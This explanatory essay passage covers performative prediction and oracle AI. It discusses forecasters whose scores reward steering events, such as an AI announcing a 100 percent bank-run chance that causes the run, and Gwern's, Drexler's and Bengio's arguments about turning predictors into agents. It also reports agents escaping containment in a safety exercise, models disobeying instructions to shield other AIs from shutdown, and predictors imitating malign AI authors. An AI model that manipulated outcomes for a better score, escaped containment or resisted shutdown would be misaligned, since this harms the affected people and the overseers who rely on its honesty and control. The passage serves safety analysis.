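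Heitzig's view that there are typically several self-consistent forecasts seems too strong for forecasts in general. The announced and real probabilities are equal at each self-consistent forecast, so both rise by the same amount between one and the next. Somewhere in between, raising the announcement by one percentage point must therefore raise the real probability by at least one point. If readers always react less strongly than that, there is only one self-consistent forecast. Several are most likely where each person's best choice depends on what everyone else expects, as in bank runs and market crashes.

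There may also be no correct forecast, because the pencil argument fails if the reaction function jumps. Suppose, as before, that the regulator guarantees every deposit whenever the forecast is above 10 percent. Any forecast of 10 percent or less is then too low, because a run has a 15 percent chance without the guarantee. Any higher forecast is too high, because the guarantee reduces the chance to 1 percent. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some critics consider smooth reactions so unrealistic that the 1954 result rarely applies. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in a well-behaved model economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg remained more optimistic, maintaining in *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986) that at least one correct prediction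 exists in most cases where public predictions defeat themselves.

A forecaster can get around the jump by randomising. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that randomised forecasts can be calibrated however abruptly people react. Calibrated means that when the forecast is about 10 percent, the event happens about 10 percent of the time. In the guarantee example, the forecaster could announce 10 percent in 64 weeks out of 100 and 10.1 percent in the other 36. Runs would happen in 15 percent of the first group and 1 percent of the second, or about 10 percent overall. Perdomo also showed that an algorithm can find such a rule efficiently without knowing the reaction function in advance. This solves Morgenstern's problem, at least if being right on average is enough.

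### One bank, worked through

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, asked whether a forecaster who wanted the best score would give a self-consistent forecast at all. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI announces the probability of a bank run, and depositors react according to

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

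The product is zero when *p* is 10, 60 or 90 percent, so these three forecasts are self-consistent. At 30 percent the product is 0.2 × (−0.3) × (−0.6) = 0.036, so the probability of a run is 30 − 5.4 = 24.6 percent. If the newspaper kept correcting its forecast to match the new probability, the forecast would fall towards 10 percent. Starting from 70 percent, it would rise towards 90. A forecast of 60 percent is self-consistent but unstable, because any small error would grow with each correction.

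The forecaster's grade comes from the quadratic score, which is a proper scoring rule: if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, honesty earns the best expected score. The score is twice the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, minus the sum of the squares of the two probabilities. If the newspaper announces *p* and the real probability is *q*, the expected score is

2[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] − p² − (1 − p)².

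If the announced chance that the bank fails is 10 percent, the actual chance becomes 10 percent, and the expected score is 2(0.01 + 0.81) − 0.01 − 0.81 = 0.82. An announcement of 90 percent also becomes accurate, and its expected score is 2(0.81 + 0.01) − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.82. The scores are equal even though the bank probably survives after the first announcement and probably fails after the second.

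If the announced forecast is 100 percent, the real probability becomes 1 − 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.946. The expected score is then 2 × 0.946 − 1 = 0.892, higher than for either honest forecast.

| Announced probability | Resulting probability of a run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

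Announcing a 100 percent chance of a run earns a higher score than any other forecast. A forecaster that cared only about its score would therefore announce 100 percent, overstating the danger by 5.4 points and very probably destroying the bank. It could do this without wanting to harm the bank or planning beyond this one forecast.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which means fitting the world as it is, from steering, which means moving the world to where the forecast does well. Suppose the newspaper has been announcing 10 percent and switches to 100. If readers ignored the change, the chance of a run would stay at 10 percent and the expected score would fall from 0.82 to −0.8. The change in readers' behaviour adds 1.692, which brings the score up to 0.892. The new forecast fits the old world much worse than the 10 percent forecast did, so its higher score is due entirely to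 steering.

The same problem arises with the log loss, which developers use to train language models. Under this loss, a forecast of 100 percent risks an infinite penalty. With the same reaction function, the forecast with the lowest expected log loss is about 97 percent, which makes a run about 94 percent likely. Its expected loss is 0.252, compared with 0.325 for an honest forecast of either 10 or 90 percent.

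### Why the best score is almost never honest

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty when the forecaster can't influence the event, but the score an honest forecaster can expect still depends on the event's probability. Under the quadratic score, the expected score is p² + (1 − p)², where p is that probability. This is 0.5 when the event is as likely as not and 1 when the outcome is certain. A forecaster who can influence the event can therefore raise its expected score by making the event more predictable.

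Raising the announcement slightly has two effects on the score. It changes how far the forecast is from the truth, and it moves the truth itself. At the best-scoring announcement between 0 and 100 percent, the two effects cancel out, which for two outcomes and the quadratic score gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − ½).

The left side is the error in the forecast. On the right, f′(p) is the slope of the reaction function, or how many points the real probability moves for each point the announced probability moves. The error is zero only if the slope is zero or the announcement is exactly 50 percent. Otherwise, a forecaster can improve on an honest forecast by changing it slightly.

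Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version for any number of outcomes and any sufficiently smooth scoring rule that strictly rewards honesty. If we draw a reaction function at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the probability that a self-consistent forecast earns the best score is zero, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Even an error of a millionth of a point counts as dishonest under the theorem, so in practice the size of the errors matters more than whether there are any.

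For two outcomes and the quadratic score, the error in the best-scoring forecast is at most the slope of the reaction function times the distance of the announcement from 50 percent. Suppose a bank is in such trouble that announcing a probability p of a run makes the real probability f(p) = 0.8 + 0.2(p − 0.8), so each extra point announced adds only a fifth of a point. The only self-consistent forecast is 80 percent, which scores 0.68. The best-scoring forecast is 90 percent, which makes a run 82 percent likely and scores 0.692. Its error is 8 points, the most the bound allows (0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08). So a unique self-consistent forecast does not guarantee an honest one, even when the public reacts weakly. With a slope of 0.01, however, the error could not exceed half a point.

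Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations with five possible outcomes. They generated 1,000 random linear reaction functions and found the best-scoring forecast for 948. They measured the error as the straight-line distance between the five announced probabilities and the five real ones. The median error was 0.076, roughly what results when one probability is five points too high and another is five points too low, and a quarter of the errors were above 0.138. They conclude that errors above 5 to 10 percent are common. But these functions let announcements change the outcomes a great deal, and they weren't chosen to resemble real audiences. The simulations therefore show that errors occur outside contrived cases, but not how large they would be for an actual newspaper. Redesigning the scoring rule can reduce the errors, but only to a limited extent when there are three or more outcomes.

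Even a forecaster forbidden to lie would prefer some honest forecasts to others. The best-scoring one is always at an extreme, because a forecaster scores better when the outcome is more predictable. In the newspaper example, 10 and 90 percent happen to tie. If depositors were slightly more nervous and the upper self-consistent forecast were 95 percent, it would score 0.905 against 0.82 for the lower one, so the forecaster would announce a 95 percent chance of a run.

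Researchers disagree about whether this kind of steering is a fault. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys a field that has developed since 2020 and studies models whose predictions change their own data. The field calls a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it produces, and performatively optimal if it does at least as well on that data as any other model would on its own. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider the optimal model typically more desirable because it has the lowest loss, whereas Oesterheld and colleagues consider the score-maximising forecast dangerous.

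Both views make sense for the cases their holders have in mind. In one of the survey's examples, a school district predicts which students are unlikely to graduate so that it can help them, and nobody would want those predictions to come true. Perdomo adds that a calibrated forecast can be useless. Suppose an event becomes certain if the forecast is 100 percent, impossible if it is 0, and a coin toss if it is 50. A forecast of 50 percent is then calibrated but uninformative, while either extreme would be perfectly accurate. But a lower loss is an improvement only if the loss measures something people want, and in the newspaper example the lowest loss comes with a bank run.

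### Does a trained predictor maximise its score?

All of this describes a forecaster that knows the reaction function and chooses its announcement to maximise the expected score. Oesterheld and colleagues make clear that these results don't show that training would produce such a forecaster, and their own analysis suggests that ordinary training wouldn't.

Suppose the newspaper's model announces 70 percent and a run follows. Ordinary training then raises the probability that the model gives to a run. This adjustment accounts for how the announcement affects the error, but it treats the run as fixed and ignores how the announcement affects depositors. The average adjustment is therefore zero only when f(p) = p. At 90 percent, a score-maximiser would still gain by going higher, but ordinary training makes no further adjustment on average. If training goes smoothly, a model that starts below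 60 percent drifts towards 10, and one that starts above 60 drifts towards 90.

Other training methods do take into account a prediction's effect on the outcome. Policy-gradient methods, which are common in reinforcement learning, try different outputs and reinforce those that score well, whatever the reason for the score. They would therefore reinforce the alarmist announcement for the run it caused. A developer who keeps whichever training setup scores best can get the same result even if each model trains in the ordinary way, as with the alarmist version of the bank-run model.

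A model's behavior after training is harder to predict. Hudson and Treutlein considered an oracle trained only on historical data, which its own predictions had never affected. It might learn to ignore the effects of its predictions, which they called being consequence-blind, or to take them into account. Both kinds of oracle would fit the data equally well, so the training loss can't be used to distinguish them. Hudson and Treutlein thought an oracle blind to all its effects would be ideal for safety but was unlikely to arise by default, and they knew of no way to train one. Consequence-invariant training is a later attempt to do so.

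They also warn that a consequence-aware oracle might push the world towards predictability in general, and that the most predictable worlds may be ones in which everybody is dead. A forecaster that optimizes only its current score has an incentive to cause one bank run. To make the whole world more predictable, it would also have to optimize its scores on later questions, or find a single question whose answer gave it that much influence.

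People consult an oracle because they want its answers to affect what they do, so Heitzig sees no point in trying to remove that influence. He worries instead about the choice between self-consistent answers, because a capable system could learn to manipulate whatever rule makes that choice. LawZero's scaffold would choose by written criteria that someone still has to write. In the newspaper example, the bank will probably survive if the rule picks the lower self-consistent forecast and will probably fail if it picks the higher one. Under ordinary training with no rule, the choice would depend on the model's starting point.

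## The case that the separation will not be kept

A newspaper's forecast can ruin a bank only if depositors read it and withdraw their money, so people still make the decisions, even if badly. Some critics of tool and oracle AIs doubt that people will keep making them. The separation holds in practice only if every owner of a predictor chooses not to connect its outputs to actuators. An owner who connects them gets results sooner and needs fewer staff, and doing so may take only a few lines of code.

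### Why agents might beat tools

The writer Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will not stick with tools, because agents are better at both acting and learning.

The argument about acting starts from Amdahl's law, the rule from computer engineering that the slowest step in a process limits how much you gain by speeding up the others. Suppose a trading firm's model takes ten minutes to produce a forecast and an employee takes another ten to approve the trade. Removing the employee would halve the total time. If a better model produces the forecast in six seconds and approval still takes ten minutes, removing the employee would make the process about a hundred times faster, because approval now accounts for nearly all of the delay.

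Human approval may also stop adding anything useful. In advanced chess, a human and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later players let several programs propose moves and picked among them. According to Gwern, by about 2007 games were increasingly decided by the humans' mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and humans today contribute mainly by preparing openings. People who approve answers they can't check also lose the skill to check them, as drivers do when they follow GPS directions.

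Chess suits this argument better than most fields do, because the winner is clear and a bad move loses only a game. In other work, a ten-minute delay hardly matters to a thirty-day forecast, and a regulator who guarantees a bank's deposits by mistake can't start again as a chess player can. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

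The less familiar argument is that a model can learn from fewer examples if it chooses them. Suppose banks fail whenever some measure of their health, on a scale from 0 to 100, falls below a fixed threshold, and a model has to locate that threshold to within a tenth of a point. If the cases arrive at random, it needs roughly a thousand. If it can choose which case to examine next, it can halve the remaining range each time, and ten cases are enough because ten halvings divide the range by 1,024. Real data are messier, but Gwern cites research that found the same pattern in active learning, where a model picks its own training examples.

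Acting also produces data that nobody has collected. The Go program AlphaGo began by predicting moves from human games, and went from professional to superhuman strength only by playing against itself. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so records of their actions contain few examples of those mistakes. A model that has only studied such records may fail badly in an unfamiliar situation, which would make it unsafe in a different way.

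Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can choose to do nothing except answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It also doesn't show how large any advantage would be, and a small one might not be worth the danger.

Much of the learning argument doesn't require actuators. Gwern counts it as an action when a neural network concentrates on one part of its input or spends longer on a hard question. A predictor with no connection to the outside world can do both, and training can favour both only because they improve accuracy. Such a predictor can't run experiments, but Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a predictor could help design them without a reinforcement-learning agent. People could then carry them out. In the threshold example this would preserve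 the whole saving, since a person would still need to collect only ten well-chosen cases. Relying on people would help much less with Go, where the program learned from far more games than anyone could have set up by hand.

### What people have already connected

Companies already sell consumers AI models that can take actions. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses websites on its user's behalf, in January 2025, and released ChatGPT agent to paying subscribers that July. OpenAI trained both to complete tasks, so neither began as a pure predictor that was later connected to tools. But both act for the user, whereas Karnofsky expected software to display its options and leave the user to act.

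In one of Gwern's examples, YouTube's recommendation system first predicted the next video, and the company later switched to a reinforcement learning method.

Human approval can also weaken gradually. The US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and Gwern saw signs that operational pressure was leading overseers to approve actions without real scrutiny. By 2019, Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people could only audit afterwards. Those papers don't show what the military has deployed. But a system that people only audit afterwards has an actuator, because an audit can correct the next decision but can't stop the current one.

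A system can also escape containment when nobody has chosen to release it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped containment during a safety exercise.

### Drexler's alternative

K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the best-developed reply to the economic argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to arrive as a growing collection of services, each performing a bounded task such as translating documents or designing spacecraft. Developing new services would itself be a service, so the collection could eventually cover everything people want done. Agents would be one kind of product among many, and progress wouldn't depend on building a single agent with broad goals.

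A very good translation system, for instance, doesn't need to represent the fact that people request its translations. Drexler suggests that developers could deliberately strip out such knowledge by making systems compete to be as compact as possible while still able to learn a wide range of tasks. Anything that didn't help with learning, including most facts about the human world, would then count against a system.

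Drexler also distinguishes taking part in every step of a process from guiding or monitoring it. Guidance and monitoring can happen outside the fast part of the process, so the argument from Amdahl's law applies much less to them. Suppose a clinic lets an AI prescribe acne creams from a short list. A doctor can guide the AI by choosing the list and monitor it by checking a sample of prescriptions every week, without delaying any patient's treatment. Drexler argues that competition gives people little incentive to hand over strategic decisions, even where it leads them to automate everything else.

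This is a good answer to the claim that competition will force us to build all-purpose agents. It is a much weaker answer to the practical claim, because many services act. A service that issues prescriptions or moves deposits has an actuator, however bounded its task. Drexler expected services to bring many risks, including making dangerous agents easier to develop.

Drexler's answer to that danger depends on timing. If highly capable services come before highly capable agents, people could use them to prepare, for example by having AI systems design attacks and defences against each other and then building the defences that hold up. In a discussion on LessWrong, mattmacdermott similarly suggested that AI might only need to remain a tool until the tools have helped to solve the safety problems of agents, and that a fairly small group of leading developers might manage to cooperate for that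 long. A temporary separation is easier to keep than a permanent one. But companies are already selling broad personal agents, so anyone relying on services coming first would have to maintain the separation for more capable systems.

### A few lines of code around a predictor

An owner can turn a predictor into an agent without retraining it. Bengio and colleagues explained in 2025 how someone could do this with the design they had proposed, by asking it what to do to achieve a goal and continuing to feed it the observations that follow from each action. A simple program could automate this process.

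1. Write down the goal, the available commands and everything that has happened so far.
2. Ask the predictor what a competent agent with this goal would do next.
3. Execute the most probable answer.
4. Add the result to the record and return to step 2.

Suppose a regulator writes such a program to keep a troubled bank open. The program can check the bank's withdrawals, lend it money, guarantee its deposits or stop. The record begins with a rumour that the bank is insolvent. All the numbers are invented.

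| Round | Most probable next command | Result added to the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check withdrawals (70%) | Withdrawals are five times the normal level |
| 2 | Lend the bank $1 billion (65%) | The bank takes the loan, but withdrawals keep rising |
| 3 | Guarantee all deposits (80%) | Withdrawals return to normal |
| 4 | Stop (90%) | The program ends |

The predictor's parameters stay the same, and every output is an ordinary forecast of what a competent official would do. It would have output the same percentages from the same records even if the program had executed nothing. Yet the program as a whole lent a billion dollars and switched to a guarantee when the loan didn't work.

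Another version of the program picks the action with the highest predicted chance of success. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio described asking a predictor for the probability that an action would achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. If a loan has a 55 percent chance of saving the bank and a guarantee has 85 percent, the program chooses the guarantee. This is Karnofsky's tool, except that it executes the best option instead of displaying it. It may also find better actions than any official would think of, since it isn't limited to predicting what people do.

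A program that searches for the best-scoring action also searches for the predictor's mistakes. Suppose the predictor wrongly judges one harmful action in a thousand to be safe. A person who asks about a single harmful action will almost certainly get a warning. A program that scores 10,000 harmful actions will find about ten that look safe, and if those ten also seem most likely to achieve the goal, it will choose one of them. A predictor can therefore be accurate enough for a person to consult but too inaccurate to use in this program.

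Bengio compares the problem to jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and proposes two remedies. The predictor would estimate how reliable each of its answers is, so that the system could reject questions it could not answer reliably. Developers would also train the part that chooses actions and the part that predicts harm as a single network, taking care not to optimise the choices where the harm predictions are uncertain. An agent trained separately might learn where the guardrail fails.

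Bengio doesn't expect the world to settle for a predictor. LawZero's research programme plans to follow the guardrail with an agent built on the same principles, because companies want agents. The argument for such an agent is that a system with a predictor at its core is still safer. Bengio and colleagues would put any agency the system needs into scaffolding code that people can audit. In the regulator's program, anyone can read the goal, delete the command to lend money, limit the number of rounds or add a line that waits for an official's approval. If reinforcement learning had produced the agent, some of its goals might exist only in its parameters, where nobody could read or edit them.

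That is an advantage if the predictor is honest. But deleting a line of code that requires approval is as easy as adding one, and Bengio acknowledged in the interview that someone could remove the guardrail or tell the AI to fend for itself. Readers also can't tell from the code why the predictor favoured a guarantee over a loan. Bengio said the same kind of mathematics would protect the agent, but the published safety theorem covers only the predictor.

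### Whose behaviour the model predicts

Step 2 of the loop is to ask what a competent agent would do. As AI improves, the most competent agent is increasingly likely to be an AI, and a good predictor would take this into account. This is a central worry in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023). The paper treats a language model as a predictor of what else would appear in a collection of text that contains the prompt. The model has to infer what sort of world and author would have produced the prompt.

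Their example is a prompt that calls for an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990, the most likely source of such a game was two brilliant human players. By 2022, it was almost certainly a computer. Inferring the author in this way could be dangerous if someone prompts a model for a research paper that completely solves the problem of making AI safe. Suppose the model assigns a one-in-a-thousand chance that a malign AI wrote any particular paper and otherwise assumes a human author, and that a malign AI would write an apparently complete solution 10 percent of the time and a human only once in 100,000 papers. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a malign AI wrote the requested paper is 91 percent. The model would then output its best guess at what such an AI would write, which might be a paper designed to manipulate its readers.

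This can happen even if no malign AI exists and the predictor isn't superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues point out that nobody should trust a human researcher doing their best to imitate a malign superintelligence. The predictor doesn't need a goal of its own either, so even a perfect solution to the problem of hidden goals would not remove the danger.

Researchers found a harmless hint of the effect in a version of GPT-3.5. The model wrote a short essay on the future of AI and then added that an AI had written it. When they asked for the author at the start of the text instead, the model gave a human name. This suggests that the essay itself made an AI author seem more likely, but the position of the question could also explain the difference, as could OpenAI's fine-tuning, which may have biased the model towards describing itself as an AI.

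One possible remedy is to add details to the prompt that make an AI author less likely, such as a disaster that destroyed the factories that make computer chips, slowing AI progress. This can't reduce the probability of an AI author to zero, because the model may assign some probability to a superintelligent AI having existed before the disaster. Hubinger and colleagues nevertheless considered careful prompting of predictive models the safest known way to get slightly superhuman work out of language models.

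Researchers have since observed related behaviour, though it isn't a direct test. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio mentioned experiments in which AI models disobeyed their instructions to protect other AIs from being shut down. He suspects that learning to imitate human text is a large part of the cause, because it is hard to see how protecting another AI would earn a model any reward. If so, a model can act on motives it learned by predicting agents. But the motive here would be a human one, and developers had usually trained such models further with rewards, so the experiments don't show that a pure predictor would behave the same way.

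Scientist AI should be less exposed to this danger when users ask whether a statement is true, because it then gives a probability instead of continuing somebody's text. The danger returns if a program queries it about what a competent agent would do next. Fornasiere and colleagues propose banning public questions about agents' behaviour, which would block that version of the loop. The other version needs questions about whether a procedure would work, and the ban would still allow many of those.

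### When a classifier of chess moves becomes a player

If the same frozen model can be a forecaster in one program and the core of an agent in another, it isn't obvious where the agency is. Commenters on LessWrong argued about this when Bengio and colleagues presented their 2025 proposal. Bengio and colleagues had said that a chess-playing AI has a goal, because it prefers winning, while an ordinary classifier has none. A commenter called raymond d replied that it would be easy to train a classifier that only labels chess moves by quality. If someone then always plays the move with the best label, the classifier has become a chess player, though nothing inside it has changed. A language model likewise "merely" predicts the next word. On this view, being able to describe a system as something other than an agent is very little evidence that it is safe.

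mattmacdermott answered that powerful agents are worrying because their outputs are selected to bring about particular outcomes, even if people try to prevent those outcomes. An agent's outputs therefore have to depend on how people will respond to them. An oracle's outputs depend only on something like truth, whatever anybody then does with them.

Suppose a father wants to lose at chess to his young daughter, so he always plays the move that a system labels worst. An honest classifier would give him the same labels it gives a player who is trying to win, and he would lose. An agent that wanted him to win, and knew his plan, would reverse the labels so that he unknowingly played the best moves. Nobody could tell the two systems apart by watching someone who always plays the move labeled best, but the difference would matter to anyone who wanted to change the goal or stop the game.

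The critic is right that a harmless-looking output format doesn't guarantee safety, because a strong enough classifier plays to win once someone executes its labels. The reply shows only that acting on an oracle's answers doesn't give the oracle a stake in the result. It also assumes that developers have built a true oracle, and mattmacdermott explicitly set aside self-fulfilling prophecies, where truth alone doesn't determine the answer. raymond d raised a similar problem about facts that nobody can check. Several models of the world might fit all the data and give different but consistent sets of answers, and people might be unable to monitor how a superintelligent system chose between them.

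Both commenters accepted that agency is a matter of degree. mattmacdermott described a scale with a system trained on a company's share price, taking many actions a second for years, at the top. Current language models trained by reinforcement learning are many steps lower, and systems whose training score depends directly on their outputs, not on what those outputs cause, are at the bottom. mattmacdermott thought an accidental agent was much less likely at the bottom, though not impossible. raymond d agreed that the proposed safeguards push systems away from agency but expected most of them to fail at superhuman ability.

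They still disagreed most sharply about accidents. According to raymond d, it is easy to turn an oracle into some kind of agent unintentionally once its outputs have any consistent effect on the world, even without a feedback loop. The case of the investment fund comes close to this, since the employee who wrote code to withdraw its deposits only wanted to save time. mattmacdermott conceded that a program which feeds results back to an oracle could produce dangerous agency as easily as long-term reinforcement learning can, but thought asking an oracle for a plan was much less worrying. Even if a little code can turn a predictor into an agent, its owners can still decide not to write it, whereas a system trained for years on a share price is almost certainly an agent already.

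## Whether training and self-updating teach a predictor to steer

Self-updating predictors fall somewhere between the oracles and the share-price traders in that argument. Weekend retraining scores the bank-run model only against actual events, but those events include depositors' reactions to earlier forecasts. If retraining on those reactions taught the model that certain forecasts make banks easier to predict, its developer would have unintentionally built a system that steers events.

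Whether training can favour some forecasts *because* of the changes they cause depends on what each update compares.

### What each kind of update can reward

Suppose the model publishes a 30 percent chance of a bank run, and the forecast itself frightens depositors. The table shows which kinds of update could reward the model for frightening them, ordered from least feedback to most.

| How the developer updates the model | What reaches the update | Can it favour a forecast for its effects? |
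|---|---|---|
| Trains once on a fixed dataset | Events from before the model existed | No |
| Retrains periodically on newer data | Runs that earlier forecasts helped to cause, recorded as ordinary outcomes | Not directly, because each new version is fitted to outcomes that have already happened |
| Updates continuously | The same outcomes, but soon after the forecast | Usually not, though some learning rules credit a forecast with the effects of the one before |
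| Keeps the version that was most accurate in use | Each version's score in the world its own forecasts produced | Yes |
| Uses reinforcement learning on outcomes | A reward for whatever followed each output | Yes |

Developers can combine these methods. For instance, they might retrain a model every weekend and also keep the more accurate of two versions, perhaps without thinking of that choice as training.

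### Where repeated retraining settles

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, with Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, worked out the mathematics of periodic retraining in 2020. They write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that the world produces once that model is in use. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D is the same whatever θ is. If it isn't, each round of retraining does the following:

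θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss ℓ(z; θ) on data z drawn from D(θₜ).

The current model always produces the data, so, as with the newspaper's model, no candidate gets credit for the different data it would have produced.

Suppose a model publishes the same forecast *p* of a bank run for every bank in a shaky group. A run is 60 percent likely when the forecast is 50 percent, and each extra point of forecast adds a quarter of a point to the real probability, so f(p) = 0.6 + 0.25(p − 0.5). If the loss is squared error, each retraining sets the new forecast to the share of banks that just suffered a run. Starting from 50 percent, the forecasts go to 60, 62.5, 63.1 and then 63.3 percent, where they stay because that is the self-consistent forecast.

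The general condition for settling in this way is ε < γ/β, where ε is the most the data can move when the parameters move by one unit. γ is the least curvature of the loss, so a larger γ means a more sharply defined best model. β is the fastest the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change. Each round multiplies the distance from the final model by at most εβ/γ. For the squared error of a single forecast, γ and β are equal, so retraining settles if raising the forecast by one percentage point moves the real probability by less than one point. In the example ε is 0.25, so each round removes three quarters of the remaining distance.

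When the condition fails, retraining may never settle on one forecast. In the earlier example, the regulator guarantees all deposits whenever the forecast is above 10 percent, which cuts the chance of a run from 15 percent to 1 percent. A model that retrains on only the latest data will forecast 15 percent, then 1, then 15 again, for as long as the policy lasts.

Strong feedback can also make forecasts grow without limit. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes those with high predictions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a video's average watch time is 6 minutes, which reflects its quality, plus 1.2 times the prediction. Starting from a prediction of zero, retraining gives 6, 13.2 and 21.8 minutes, and the predictions keep growing. Hardt's remedy is to add a penalty to the loss, equal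 to a constant δ times the square of the prediction. The predictions then settle whenever the feedback strength, here 1.2, is below 1 + δ. With δ = 0.5, the prediction settles at 20 minutes, and the prediction for a video of half the quality settles at 10, so the ranking is right. But people watch the better video for an average of 30 minutes, so the penalty stabilizes the prediction at a value that is a third too low.

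Hardt also shows that two rounds of retraining are enough to measure the strength of the feedback. In the bank example, the forecast rose by 10 points and then by 2.5, and the ratio of the second rise to the first is 0.25, the feedback strength we started with. An auditor with three successive versions of a model could do the same calculation if the world's response was this regular and nothing else was changing.

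Retraining of this kind doesn't lead to steering, at least in the simple case. In the bank example, a forecast of 70 percent has the lowest expected loss. It makes a run 65 percent likely, and its expected squared error is 0.230, compared with 0.232 for the honest forecast of 63.3 percent. But if the model began at 70 percent, the next retraining would lower its forecast to 65, and later ones would take it to 63.3. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that the best-scoring model is usually much harder to find than a stable one, because finding it requires exploring how the data respond to many different models, whereas retraining needs only the data from the current one.

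### Runaway loops with no incentive to steer

A feedback loop can do a lot of damage even when the predictor isn't rewarded for the effects of its predictions. Some police forces send officers where software predicts crime, then add the crimes those officers discover to the software's data. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process as an urn containing red balls for neighbourhood A and black balls for neighbourhood B. Each day the police draw a ball, send their only officer to the matching neighbourhood and put the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, they add another ball of that colour. The share of black balls is the model's estimate of B's share of crime.

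Suppose the officer discovers a crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B, so B should get 52.4 percent of the visits. If the urn starts with equal numbers of balls, B gets half the visits and about 52.4 percent of the new balls, which is the correct share. But once B has 52.4 percent of all the balls, it gets 52.4 percent of the visits, and its share of new balls rises to 54.8 percent. In the long run, the officer goes only to B. If the two crime rates are exactly equal, B's share settles at a random level that depends on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start.

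Ensign and colleagues then ran the urn model with estimates of drug use in the two areas of Oakland, California, that had the most recorded incidents. The busier area should have received 56.7 percent of the police, but over 1,000 simulated days its share approached 100 percent. Adding crimes that residents had reported reduced the error but didn't eliminate it.

The urn holds only a count of crimes already discovered. It doesn't compare patrol plans or reward a forecast for what it causes. An ordinary accuracy check wouldn't reveal the problem, because once every officer is in B, every newly discovered crime is in B too, and a forecast that puts all crime there looks perfect.

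Ensign and colleagues propose fixing this by discarding some of the data. If police spend 90 percent of their days in A and 10 percent in B, the software should discard 90 percent of the crimes they discover in A and 10 percent in B. With this correction, the simulated shares moved to the right values. The method assumes that officers discover crimes in proportion to how many occur, which real officers may not do.

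Similar loops can arise in medicine. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes models that predict whether a patient will die. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because the model predicts death, the patient's death enters the data as evidence that the model was right. Models that predict which patients will return to hospital can have the opposite problem. A high-risk score prompts follow-up care that keeps the patient well, so such patients look low-risk in the next training data. A retrained model might then lower their scores, and the hospital might stop that care.

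In all of these cases, a developer has to correct the data, for example by recording which patients received extra care, because there is no incentive to remove. This would be necessary even if the predictor certainly had no goals.

### Selection can reveal a hidden incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested directly whether learners come to steer. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for an algorithm changing the distribution of its own inputs. The algorithm has an incentive to cause such a shift whenever the shift would improve its score. The incentive is hidden if the algorithm learns as though the incentive didn't exist. They wanted to know which training methods keep it hidden.

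In the simplest test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero. The loss is the squared error, so the best honest prediction is zero for both. But whenever the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other loses all its randomness on the next step. If each number has a variance of 1, an honest learner has an average loss of 2. A learner that always predicts just over 0.5 for the first number forecasts it less accurately, which adds about 0.25 to the loss, but makes the second number fully predictable on the next step, which removes 1. Its average loss is therefore about 1.25.

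Ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters slightly after each error, passed this test. The learner almost never exploited the incentive, because each adjustment depends only on the current error, and on average these adjustments move the prediction back to zero.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many copies of a learner train side by side. At regular intervals, the program replaces the worst-performing fifth of the copies with duplicates of the best-performing fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each copy still learns by gradient descent with the same loss. But with large populations and short intervals, the learners often ended up predicting more than 0.5. A copy that happened to predict more than 0.5 soon had an easier number to predict and a lower loss, so the program duplicated it. Large populations made such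 copies more common, and short intervals let the program duplicate them more often. The developer who kept the alarmist version of the bank-run model made the same kind of selection by hand.

In another test, Krueger and colleagues designed a game in which a learner that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point on the next step. They set the learner to maximise only its immediate reward, so it should never have cooperated. With population-based training, which compares copies of the learner, it often did, even when the program compared the copies after every step. Their explanation is that a copy that cooperates now was probably also cooperating a step ago and is still collecting the benefit. The test also suggests that continuous updating can sometimes have this effect without a population.

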